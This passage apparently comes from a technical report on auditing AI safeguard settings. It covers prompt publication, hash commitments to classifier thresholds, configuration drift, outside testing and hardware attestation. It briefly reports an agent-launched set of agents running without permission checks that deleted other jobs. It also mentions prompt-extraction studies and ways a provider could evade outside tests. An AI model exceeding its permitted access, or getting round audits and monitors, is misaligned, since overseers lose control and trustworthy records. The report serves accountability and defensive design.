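| Disclosure to an auditor only | Nothing, unless the auditor leaks it | Yes, until the auditor sees the records | Nothing beyond the auditor's word |

### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps. The archive goes back to July 2024, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). The page for Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from 15 October 2025 and an update from 18 January 2026. Readers have to compare the versions themselves, and the prompts don't list an author or approver.

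Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes turning Anthropic's published system prompts into a Git repository, with commits openly back-dated to match the prompts. A program updates it daily. The repository makes changes between prompts easy to read and creates a copy outside Anthropic's control. If the company rewrote an old prompt now, someone could find the mismatch. For prompts older than his collection, Willison had only the text Anthropic was displaying when he copied it.

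A full-text history lets readers investigate detailed questions. Willison ran a script over every earlier prompt and found that Fable 5.1's prompt was the first to send users to websites outside Anthropic. He also noticed a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, added within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. He doubts the timing was a coincidence, but readers can't tell from the text whether he is right.

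A change that matters more for safety also has no stated reason. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) noticed the removal of a paragraph telling Claude not to foster over-reliance or encourage people to keep talking to it. He suggests that, at best, the paragraph was removed because it made Claude end conversations too abruptly and, at worst, because it reduced use of the product. An investigator would need the internal proposal and approval to find out which.

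A missing rule may also have moved somewhere else. Anthropic explains in its *System prompts* index that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, and the updates don't apply to its API. Willison found that a rule about ending abusive conversations had gone from Fable 5.1's published prompt. When he asked the model, it described detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished section. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. (Breunig worked from a leaked copy, which included search instructions as well.)

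OpenAI publishes more about the behaviour it wants than about the prompts it uses. Its long Model Spec describes how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and stay within safety limits. OpenAI keeps the source in a GitHub repository, where readers can compare versions. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise dated updates, such as one on 18 August 2026 about appropriate relationships with teenagers.

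These dates don't show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it usually aims zero to three months ahead of the present. The Spec also leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. An auditor can't tell from this description which people approved a particular sentence.

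In the Model Spec, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders can't check this because its system instructions are not public, for reasons that include security and misuse, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco. A cryptographic commitment to each system prompt would at least let an auditor test the promise against the wording used on a given day.

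OpenAI's release notes describe changes to its models' settings in words. On 22 January 2026 the company announced a system prompt change to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but it didn't include the new text. The GPT-4o prompt from the time of the flattery problem had also told the model to adapt to the user's tone, and readers of the announcement couldn't tell whether similar wording had returned.

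Another entry shows that a changelog can include only what its writers know. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced two of the settings that control how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons, and lowered a third, called Extended, by mistake. It restored Extended on 4 February and explained the error in that day's entry, which doesn't include the old or new values or anyone's name. An automatic record of the settings would have included the accidental change on 10 January, before anyone had noticed it.

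Some developers publish the prompts of their coding tools along with the code. Willison's *system-prompts* links to the prompts for OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe in public GitHub repositories. xAI's repository for Grok was more unusual because it covered a consumer chatbot, but the company had stopped updating it by the end of 2025.

| Publication | Dates | Differences | Authors | Approvers |
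|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat prompts | Yes | Readers compare full texts | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | Readers compare full texts, with summaries from OpenAI | Described as a large group | Described as a group |
| OpenAI's release notes | Yes | In words, usually without the setting's value | Not named | Not named |
| Codex and Vibe prompts | Commit dates | Readers compare commits | Whatever name a commit states | Not part of a Git commit |

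None of these publications gives a history of the thresholds at which classifiers block requests.

### How secret prompts are

Publishing a prompt gives away less than it seems to, because many prompts leak anyway. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) and *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both found that most of the models tested would reveal hidden system prompt text to a persistent questioner. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, warns developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

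A leaked prompt, such as the text that users extracted from Grok, is a poor record, and the company can decline to confirm it. Secrecy may therefore fail to keep prompts from people determined to evade the safeguards, while leaving auditors without a reliable history. Full publication seems better for most system prompts.

Thresholds and filter rules are easier to keep confidential. They are often stored in software around the model, so the model never receives them and can't repeat them. Users can estimate a threshold by observing which requests the service blocks, but this is slower and less exact than reading the number. A commitment is most useful for settings like these.

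### Hiding and binding

A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the company hands to somebody else in March and opens in April. It needs two properties:

- Hiding means that nobody can learn the value from the commitment before the company opens it.
- Binding means that the company cannot open the commitment to a different value from the one it put in.

The commitment needs to be binding, because otherwise the company could choose between 0.85 and 0.95 after an incident. It also needs to be hiding, because otherwise it would effectively publish the value.

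Anthropic already uses commitments for software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), the company's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Over 99% were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. The researchers published hashes of some of the documents they were withholding "to hold ourselves accountable", and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

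Anthropic (2026) has since expanded this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Before the company notifies a project's maintainer, readers see only a hash and a date. They see the flaw's severity once the company has sent the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the page with a mark. This rule is worth copying for safeguards because it prevents a company from removing an awkward commitment without trace.

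Anthropic takes the ledger's "Date committed" from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. The date alone therefore doesn't prove when the commitment existed. But anyone who saved the page on 2 November can prove that the hashes on it existed by then.

### A threshold in 101 guesses

A detailed report on a software flaw is hard to guess, but a threshold isn't. Suppose the company publishes the plain hash

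C = H(0.95)

where H is a sound hash function. Nobody can run H backwards, but a curious reader doesn't need to. A threshold with two decimals can only be 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, which makes 101 possible values. The reader hashes each of them and looks for C, a job that takes a laptop far less than a second. If every value is equally likely, the reader will find the right one after 51 guesses on average. The commitment is binding, because the company can't find another threshold with the same hash, but it hides nothing.

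Longer settings can have the same weakness. A reader who has a leaked copy of a prompt, and knows that the company has changed only a word limit, needs to try only the plausible limits. A plain hash would also let the leaker prove that the copy is exact by showing that its hash matches. If the team restores 0.80 in April, the old hash reappears and everyone can see that the team has reversed the change.

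Build provenance includes a plain hash of the whole configuration bundle, but this hash is no safer. Someone with the rest of the bundle would still need at most 101 guesses to find the missing threshold.

To fix this, the company can hash a long random number together with the value:

C = H(r, v)

where v is the threshold and r is a fresh random number of 256 bits. The reader now has to guess r as well, so the 101 possibilities become 101 × 2²⁵⁶, far more than any computer could try. To open the commitment, the company reveals r and v, and anyone can recompute the hash.

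The random number doesn't weaken binding. To claim 0.85 instead of 0.95, the company would need some r′ for which H(r′, 0.85) equals H(r, 0.95). Even if it chose both random numbers in advance, finding a matching pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a sound 256-bit hash function. SHA-1 would be a bad choice because collisions are practical to compute and the company has a reason to prepare one.

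Three mistakes could undo the repair:

- If the software derives r from the clock, an outsider may be able to guess it.
- If r can have any length, the company might move a digit from the end of r to the start of v and claim a different value with the same hash. A fixed length for r prevents this.
- If the company loses r, nobody can open the commitment. An auditor should treat that as a failed check, since a company with something to hide could lose the number on purpose.

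The company can protect a whole bundle in the same way by adding a file containing a new random number to each release. An auditor who receives that file can still rebuild the bundle and compare the hashes.

### A separate commitment for each setting

An auditor investigating one threshold shouldn't need to see every prompt and filter rule. If the company hashed all its settings together, it would have to reveal all of them to open the commitment. It should therefore commit to each setting separately. For setting i in release n, the commitment is

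Cₙ,ᵢ = H(rₙ,ᵢ, nameᵢ, n, vₙ,ᵢ)

Including the name stops the company from presenting a spam filter's threshold as the one for biological weapons. The release number stops it from using a January value to answer a question about March. For Ana's release, with made-up hashes, the records might look like this:

| Setting (private) | Value (private) | Random number (private) | Commitment (in the log) |
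|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's threshold | 0.95 | 91e4...07bd | 3fa8...c61e |
| A second classifier's threshold | 0.70 | 5c20...e9a3 | b714...08f2 |
| Filter rules | Full text | d86f...412b | 60cd...97a5 |

The scheme would work as follows:

1. After Ben's approval at 14:05, the release program draws a new random number for every setting and computes the commitments.
2. It adds them to a transparency log, and independent witnesses countersign the log's new state.
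3. The servers load the release at 14:40.
4. In April, an auditor asks about Ana's threshold. The company gives the auditor its name, the release number, 0.95 and the random number 91e4...07bd.
5. The auditor recomputes 3fa8...c61e and confirms that the log already contained it on 3 March.

The second threshold and the filter rules stay hidden because each has its own random number. The auditor can then ask for the disclosed threshold's value in the previous release and see that it was 0.80. A different auditor next year would have to get the same two values. With ordinary confidential disclosure, the company could show each auditor a different history and rely on their confidentiality agreements to keep them from comparing what they saw.

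The random numbers also let an auditor prove to a court or a regulator what the threshold was. But if the auditor leaks them, anyone can confirm the secret value, so the company should hand over only the ones needed for the audit.

### What outsiders can still infer

A new commitment appears in the log whenever the company changes a safeguard. If one appears at 14:30 and the service begins answering riskier requests at 14:40, users may guess that the company has raised a threshold. People looking for weaknesses could watch the log and start testing whenever it changes. A burst of changes, such as five releases in one night, would also suggest an emergency.

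The company can hide which setting changed by making a new commitment for every setting in each release. Each commitment uses a new random number, so even an unchanged threshold gets a different commitment. But to confirm that Ana's threshold stayed the same for a year, the auditor has to open one commitment for each release.

To hide when its settings change, a company has to publish commitments on a fixed schedule. Suppose it has 200 settings and publishes a new set of commitments every hour, whether or not anything has changed. At 32 bytes each, the commitments would take up about 56 megabytes a year, which is trivial to store. However, a new threshold would have to wait for the next hourly entry before the servers could load it. If the company made an exception for urgent tightening, the change could be in effect for up to an hour without an outside record.

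### What a commitment leaves unproved

An opened commitment proves that the company had fixed a value by a certain time, but not that it had fixed only one. The company could log one commitment to 0.85 and another to 0.95 for the same threshold, then open whichever looks better after an incident. The log's rules should allow exactly one commitment for each setting in each release. The auditor should choose which commitments to open and check that no setting's name appears twice in a release.

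It also does not prove that the company committed to every setting. The flag that kept Anthropic's biological classifiers away from contractor traffic could have been missing from such a list even if every listed threshold was correct. The company can commit to an inventory of its settings and let the auditor compare it with the code that reads them. This would reveal a forgotten flag, but not one in a program that the company fails to disclose.

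Like a signature or build provenance, an opened commitment doesn't prove that the servers used 0.95 or that 0.95 was a good choice. If the company also committed to the test report that Ben saw, it couldn't later understate how many previously blocked harmful requests got through, but people would still have to decide whether that number was acceptable.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about a setting

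A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could use one to show the public that a committed threshold was within an allowed range, say 0.70 to 0.95, without disclosing the number. A plain hash commitment can't do this cheaply, so the company would use a different formula, known as a Pedersen commitment:

C = gᵛ hʳ

Here v is the threshold as a whole number, such as 95, and r is again random. The values g and h are fixed, public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to write h as a power of g. The commitment hides v completely, and it is binding as long as nobody can find that power. A sufficiently large quantum computer could find it, so the commitment is less suitable for records that must last for decades.

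The allowed range contains 26 values. In a standard construction, the company answers a mathematical challenge honestly for the true value and simulates answers for the other 25. A checker can confirm that one of the answers is real but can't tell which. The proof uses two 32-byte numbers for each possible value, or 1,664 bytes in total, and a laptop can make or check it in a fraction of a second.

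The same formula can let the company prove that it didn't make a particular kind of change, while hiding the direction and size of the change it made. Dividing the old commitment by the new one gives a commitment to the old threshold minus the new one. The company can then prove that this difference is between 0 and 100, which shows that it didn't raise the threshold. With 101 possible differences, the proof takes about 6.5 kilobytes. The company couldn't prove this for Ana's change, because 80 minus 95 is negative.

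Other statements take much more work to prove. To prove that a hidden prompt contains a certain sentence, the company would need a general-purpose proof system and engineers who know how to use it, and a mistake in the program could leak the prompt or accept a false claim. To prove that a classifier gave a request a score of 0.87, the proof must cover every step of the classifier's calculation. If this took a thousand times as much computing as running the classifier, a check that normally takes 50 milliseconds would take 50 seconds to prove. The company could do this for a sample of requests but not for all its traffic.

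These proofs have the same blind spots as the commitments they rely on. They are worth the trouble when a company wants to convince people who aren't allowed to see the settings and don't trust any auditor to check on their behalf. An auditor who is allowed to see Ana's threshold can check it by recomputing one hash.

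## Why does the running configuration differ from the recorded one?

Ana's commit, Ben's approval and the signed bundle can all show a threshold of 0.95 while one of the company's servers still blocks at 0.80. A difference between the recorded and running configurations is called drift. It is often accidental, and it can last for months because a server with the wrong threshold keeps answering requests and reports no error.

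### From the repository to a live request

A setting passes through several programs on its way from the repository to a user's request, and any of them can replace it. The release program first copies the bundle to the servers. Companies often do this in stages so that a fault reaches only a few users at first. During the rollout, some servers use the old threshold while others use the new one, and the rollout may stall halfway. A server that has received the new file may also keep using the old threshold from a cache, a copy kept in memory to save time.

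The configuration can also change when a request arrives. The user may be in an experiment that gives 5% of people a threshold of 0.90, or a feature switch may route the request around the classifier. Another program fills in the prompt template's variables and sometimes adds text, as xAI's did before Grok's July 2025 failure.

The service then chooses a model, and the name a customer requests may refer to a different version this week than last week. A classifier can also change while keeping the same name. If an engineer installs a new version that scores a request at 0.96 instead of 0.87, a service with a threshold of 0.95 blocks the request, although Ben expected it to get through.

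Emergency edits may skip this route. Willison (2025) describes OpenAI's late-night prompt edit of April 2025 as a temporary fix while the company replaced the model. The next release may silently undo such an edit if nobody copies it into the repository, or the edit may outlast the emergency by months if nobody removes it.

Old instructions can also stay in place after everyone has forgotten them. In an incident that thezvi recounts from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an employee asked an AI agent to start other agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of legacy instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff found out because the first agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. The report also describes misconfigured filters that failed to remove certain transcripts from training data for several generations of models.

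### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because one of its servers was running old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
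2. In 2005, engineers moved the part that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. They did not retest the old function.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once activated it.
4. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages. One of them missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second technician should check, and nobody noticed.
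5. On 1 August, orders with the switch set to "yes" reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch woke Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, losing the firm roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the charges.

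The switch had the same value on every server, but the code that read it differed, so comparing settings alone would not have revealed the problem. A company that checks for drift therefore needs to compare the software on its servers as well as the settings.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Staff could have made that comparison without knowing about Power Peg.

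### AI developers' postmortems

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping faults. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers intended for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and at the peak on 31 August the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

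The second fault was a server misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared after engineers rewrote the code that selects each piece of text. They removed a December 2024 workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding another bug. That bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

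Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed its first fixes on 2 and 4 September. It had a record of the 29 August change, and complaints rose sharply that day, but staff didn't immediately connect the two and had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Their tests had also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Even the incident's end date depends on which record an auditor reads. Anthropic's public status page for it, *Model output quality* (2025), marks it as resolved on 17 September, but according to the postmortem linked there, the routing fix was still being rolled out to customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

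The following spring, a different kind of drift affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. From 26 March 2026, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It has also built tools for auditing prompt changes, but these might not have caught this bug, which removed text from the conversation without anyone editing the system prompt.

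Sometimes a setting changes as intended but the change isn't recorded. OpenAI (2026) reports losing part of the audit log that business customers use to see changes to their accounts. In November 2025 the company split one service into several and failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish log entries. The log stopped recording 18 types of event, including new access keys and changes to usage limits, for the affected parts of the service. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the gap from customers on 19 February 2026 and fixed the cause within two and a half hours, but it could not recover who had made the changes. For some types of event, it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item.

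Faults that stop a service are much easier to find. On 3 February 2026, a configuration change introduced an unexpected type of data and disrupted ChatGPT logins and conversations. OpenAI (2026) reports that it contained the problem in most regions within 51 minutes.

| Fault | Time until the fix | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's old code, once active | About 45 minutes | Millions of unwanted trades |
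| OpenAI's login failure | Just under 3 hours | Error messages |
| Claude's misconfigured servers | 8 days | Stray foreign characters and obvious code errors |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | Forgetful answers |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 days until the first fix | Worse answers for some users |
| OpenAI's missing log entries | About 3 months | Gaps in a log |
| Anthropic's bypassed biological classifiers | About 11 months | Answers to requests that should have been blocked |

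The least noticeable faults lasted longest in these cases, though these are only the ones that companies or regulators chose to publish. Ana's threshold belongs near the bottom of the table because, if a server used 0.95 by mistake, the people whose requests got through would have little reason to complain.

### Comparing the declared and live settings

A reconciler is a program that regularly compares the approved configuration with what the servers have loaded. If D is the approved bundle, Lᵢ is the configuration in use on server i, and H is the hash function, the reconciler reports every server for which

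H(Lᵢ) ≠ H(D)

A check that compares the running configuration with the approved one needs to allow some time for normal releases. On 3 March the build platform finished Ana's bundle at 14:12, so every server differed from the approved configuration until 14:40. A limit of 30 minutes would have narrowly avoided a false alarm.

The server should report the values it is using, not the contents of the file on its disk, because otherwise a cached 0.80 would go unnoticed. The comparison should also include the software and classifier versions. Somebody has to keep the list of servers complete, since the reconciler can only check the machines on it. The reconciler can also miss brief changes. If it checks every five minutes, an administrator could raise a threshold and restore it two minutes later without triggering a report.

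A company could let the reconciler correct any difference it finds. That would have repaired a missed server quickly, but it could also undo an emergency edit. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.60 to stop an attack, and a minute later the reconciler restores 0.80. The reconciler would be safer if it corrected only values weaker than the approved ones and alerted someone about the rest. It should also save the incorrect value before overwriting it, or the repair will destroy the evidence.

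A reconciler also can't detect a mistake in the approved configuration itself. If the flag that bypassed Anthropic's biological classifiers was part of the approved settings, every server would have matched them for all eleven months. A version of the check that Knight lacked would have been more useful. The company could compare the number of requests its models answered with the number its classifiers scored. If the models answered 1,000,000 and the classifiers scored only 990,000, someone should investigate the other 10,000.

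### A record with every request

To establish what happened to one user at 14:20, an investigator needs a record of that request. The server could store

e = (time, server, software, model, H(p), t, s(x), action)

where p is the rendered prompt, t the active threshold, s(x) the classifier's score, and the action is to block or answer. For the change on 3 March, the two methods would record the following.

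| Time | Reconciler | Record of a request scoring 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:39 | Approved 0.95, all eight servers at 0.80, release pending | Threshold 0.80, blocked |
| 14:41 | Approved 0.95, all eight servers at 0.95, match | Threshold 0.95, answered |
| 14:41, if the release had missed server 8 | Approved 0.95, server 8 at 0.80, mismatch | On server 8: threshold 0.80, blocked |

The prompt's hash is harder to use than the threshold. If the template includes the current time, the rendered prompt and its hash change every minute, so there is no single approved hash to compare with. The server should also store the template's hash and the values of its variables. An investigator can then fill in the template with those values and compare the result's hash with the rendered prompt's hash. If the hashes differ, some other program changed or added to the text. If they match, the investigator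 still has to read the values, because one of them could contain an extra instruction.

The server has to compute the hash from the exact text it passes to the model. If it does so earlier, the hash won't cover anything that later code adds. The recording program also shouldn't depend on the safeguard it describes. The flag that bypassed Anthropic's biological classifiers also switched off their logging. A separate program could have written "classifier not run" for each exchange.

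The company needs little storage if it keeps only these short records. At 200 bytes each, records of 100 million requests a day would take up 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7 terabytes a year. Storing a full prompt of 20 kilobytes with every request would take a hundred times as much space. Most of that text would be identical, so the company can store each template once and refer to it by its hash.

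Privacy is a bigger problem. A record that links a user to a score of 0.87 on a biological weapons classifier is sensitive even without the conversation, and the score may be wrong. The prompt's variable values may include a name or location. If the company hashes them, it should add a secret random number, as it would for a commitment. It could also separate the records from users' names, restrict who can reconnect them, and delete the personal values after a few months. An auditor could then still confirm the threshold, but could not reproduce the full prompt once those values were deleted.

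Short records could also reduce the need to read people's conversations. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. With a record of the type of server that handled each request, staff could have found the misrouted ones without seeing what anyone wrote. The bug in text selection would have been harder to find this way, since the servers were running the intended code.

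Some investigations need the conversations themselves. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's search for misuse during the eleven-month gap flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Hashes and thresholds would have shown which exchanges bypassed the classifiers, but not whether anyone had asked about weapons.

The company writes both kinds of record, so an auditor who distrusts the company needs other evidence, such as hardware attestation or tests of how the service behaves.

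### Testing the service from outside

Customers who pay for a large AI model can't see whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one. One likely substitute is a quantized model, which stores the same weights less precisely and costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* whether such a substitution is detectable from the model's answers. They used models with publicly available weights, so they could run the genuine version for comparison.

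They first trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantized version, using 10,000 training samples from each. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same method had identified different models about 98% of the time and distinguished larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time.

Asking the model what it was did not work either. Models could often name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were correct. A provider could also mislead the tester with a system prompt. When the researchers told other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually identified themselves as LLaMA.

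The third method, model equality testing, compares two collections of answers statistically. Let P be the genuine model's distribution of answers and Q the provider's. The test estimates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from P, y and y′ are answers from Q, and E is the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of one). If the distributions are the same, answers from different collections should resemble each other as much as answers from the same collection, and the result should be close to zero. To decide whether a result is large enough to matter, the tester repeatedly shuffles the two collections together, splits them at random and recalculates it.

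Cai and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag an honest provider 5% of the time. For the smaller models, it detected a quantized substitute in fewer than 20% of trials, even when the provider used the substitute for every request. It did better with two 70-billion-parameter models, but less well when the provider mixed genuine and substitute answers. When 20% of the answers came from the substitute, the test detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

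A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Different software can make the same model produce noticeably different answers, so an honest provider could fail the test. Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, give stronger evidence where available. In March 2025, OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but Anthropic did not provide them.

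None of these methods is well suited to Ana's change, because the model stays the same. Suppose that 0.01% of requests score at least 0.80 but less than 0.95, so the service treats them differently after the change. The equality test failed even when 20% of answers came from another model. A tester would need to send about 30,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including even one that the change affected, and would also have to know that the service used to block it. If the model refused the request once it got past the classifier, the change might not be visible.

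A tester could do much better by sending a fixed set of previously blocked requests every day. Suppose the set contains 200 requests, and 10 of them score between the two thresholds. Those 10 will start to get through after 14:40 on 3 March, which would be good evidence that something had changed and would date the change to within a day. However, the tester would have to find the borderline requests by trial and error, without seeing their scores. The company might also suspend an account that kept sending them, or recognise the set and handle it separately.

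The result would also have more than one explanation. After Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the classifier let through many more harmless requests but still generally blocked harmful ones. A tester who sent only plainly harmful requests would probably have noticed no change. One who sent harmless biology questions would have seen many of them get through, but could not have told from the answers whether Anthropic had retrained the classifier or raised its threshold.

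## Can hardware attestation show which safeguards handled a request?

Outside tests can suggest that a safeguard has changed, but with hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement of which software and settings it loaded. This depends on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a machine. The processor keeps other programs out of the enclave and usually encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there. Companies mainly use enclaves to protect customers' data from whoever hosts it, but an auditor of safeguards would want to confirm that the server that answered a request used a threshold of 0.95.

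### From start-up to a signed measurement

Suppose Ana's company runs its classifier and threshold file inside an enclave. An attestation would then work as follows:

1. Before the release, the company publishes the hashes that the software and settings should produce.
2. As the server starts, the processor hashes each component before running it and stores the result in a register, a small area that ordinary programs can't overwrite. These stored hashes are the measurement.
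3. A client, such as a user's phone or an auditor's laptop, sends the server a random number.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that never leaves the hardware. The company can't reuse yesterday's attestation, because it would contain a different random number.
5. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the published one.
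6. If they match, the client encrypts its request so that only this enclave can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

One register can cover many components because the processor adds to its value instead of replacing it. If ρ is the current value, z the next component and H the hash function, the new value is

ρ′ = H(ρ, H(z))

A register's final value depends on every component measured and on their order. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists the registers for TDX, Intel's enclave technology. They cover the firmware, its configuration, the bootloader, and the kernel together with its start-up options. Another register is free for events the operator chooses to record.

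These registers don't automatically cover a threshold. If the processor measures the file containing the threshold, changing it from 0.95 to 0.99 changes the measurement and the client refuses to connect. But if the server fetches the threshold from a database a minute after starting, the measurement is the same for both values and the client accepts either.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the main deployed system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains, the company adds the measurements of all the system's code to a public append-only log, and a device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in that log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, so an auditor who sees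 that the software has changed might have to wait months to examine it.

The servers run only code on a signed list, and nobody can add to that list while a server is running. Apple also left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and type commands, so an engineer like Carla could not open a session and edit a file.

Researchers can check much of this themselves. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for verifying the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. The company offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on its servers. But it has released source code for only some components, and Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that outsiders can't rebuild the software and compare hashes. They had to reverse-engineer Apple's compiled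 programs on the user's device to learn what they do. Even when the log proves that a server runs a particular file, researchers still have to work out what that file does.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple still approves all the software. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the full set of protections would arrive gradually during that summer's preview.

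### Prompts and settings in Apple's system

Apple designed these servers to prove how they handle users' data, and the proof only partly covers safeguards. It protects the model files from alteration in the same way as the code. But the user's device sends the prompt, the choice of model and the generation settings with each request, so the server's measurement does not include them.

Dittmar and colleagues demonstrated this by switching off security protections on a Mac and sending their own requests, which named a model and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In a test of bias in ranking job applicants, they also modified the system prompt to force the model to choose between identical candidates. The server's attestation would have been the same with either prompt. An investigator would have to examine the software on the device to find out which instructions an ordinary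 user's request contained.

Some settings on the servers can also change after start-up. Apple's updated security guide has a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties" and an appendix on the services that use them, according to a contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. The list doesn't show whether any of these properties is a safety setting. Apple's overviews describe how it measures code, but not where it would keep a blocking threshold, so an auditor would have to trace each safeguard through the software.

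Even a safeguard in published code may be inactive. Apple's servers require a signed token from each device, and the published source code includes a signature check. When the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, the servers still accepted the token, so the researchers concluded that the check exists but doesn't seem to be switched on. A company could likewise attest to a program that contains a biological weapons filter while a setting keeps the filter off.

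### Tinfoil's configuration file

Tinfoil, a smaller company that runs AI models in enclaves, includes a configuration file in its measurement. The file, which Tinfoil keeps in a public GitHub repository, lists the hash of the model's weights and the exact software packages to run. When an engineer releases a new version, an automated workflow builds the server's software, calculates the expected measurement, signs it and records it in Sigstore's public log.

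The workflow also puts the configuration file's hash among the operating system's start-up options, which the processor measures. During start-up, the server compares the file on its disk with that hash. The weights load too late for the processor to measure them, so the server checks every block it reads against a hash tree whose root is in the configuration file. If Ana's threshold were in the file too, changing the threshold would change the measurement. But everyone could read the threshold in the public repository, so a company that wanted to keep its threshold confidential would have to publish a cryptographic commitment to it instead.

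Tinfoil's client software compares the running server's measurement with the signed one before sending any text. For ordinary requests, the client checks a router, which runs in its own enclave and checks the model's server. The link between each model and its repository is part of the router's measured code, so Tinfoil can't quietly redirect a model to another repository. However, the router accepts the latest signed release from the right repository, so a new release with a weaker setting would pass, although it would leave a public trace.

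Tinfoil's router publishes each model's current release and the servers it has accepted, and every answer includes the name of the server that produced it. A user who saved the published information along with an answer from 14:41 could later connect that answer to one release and its configuration file. An investigator with only the answer would have to rely on Tinfoil's records of which release was running at the time.

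A configuration file can also refer to values that the processor doesn't measure. In Cocoon, a network that runs AI models in enclaves, the processor measures the configuration templates but not some of the values that fill them, such as server addresses, because these change often. Cocoon's documentation, *TDX and Guest Images*, describes this as safe on the grounds that the values can't affect security or correctness. That may be true of an address, but a threshold or part of a prompt would need to be measured.

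| Location of the setting | Does the server's attestation cover it? |
|---|---|
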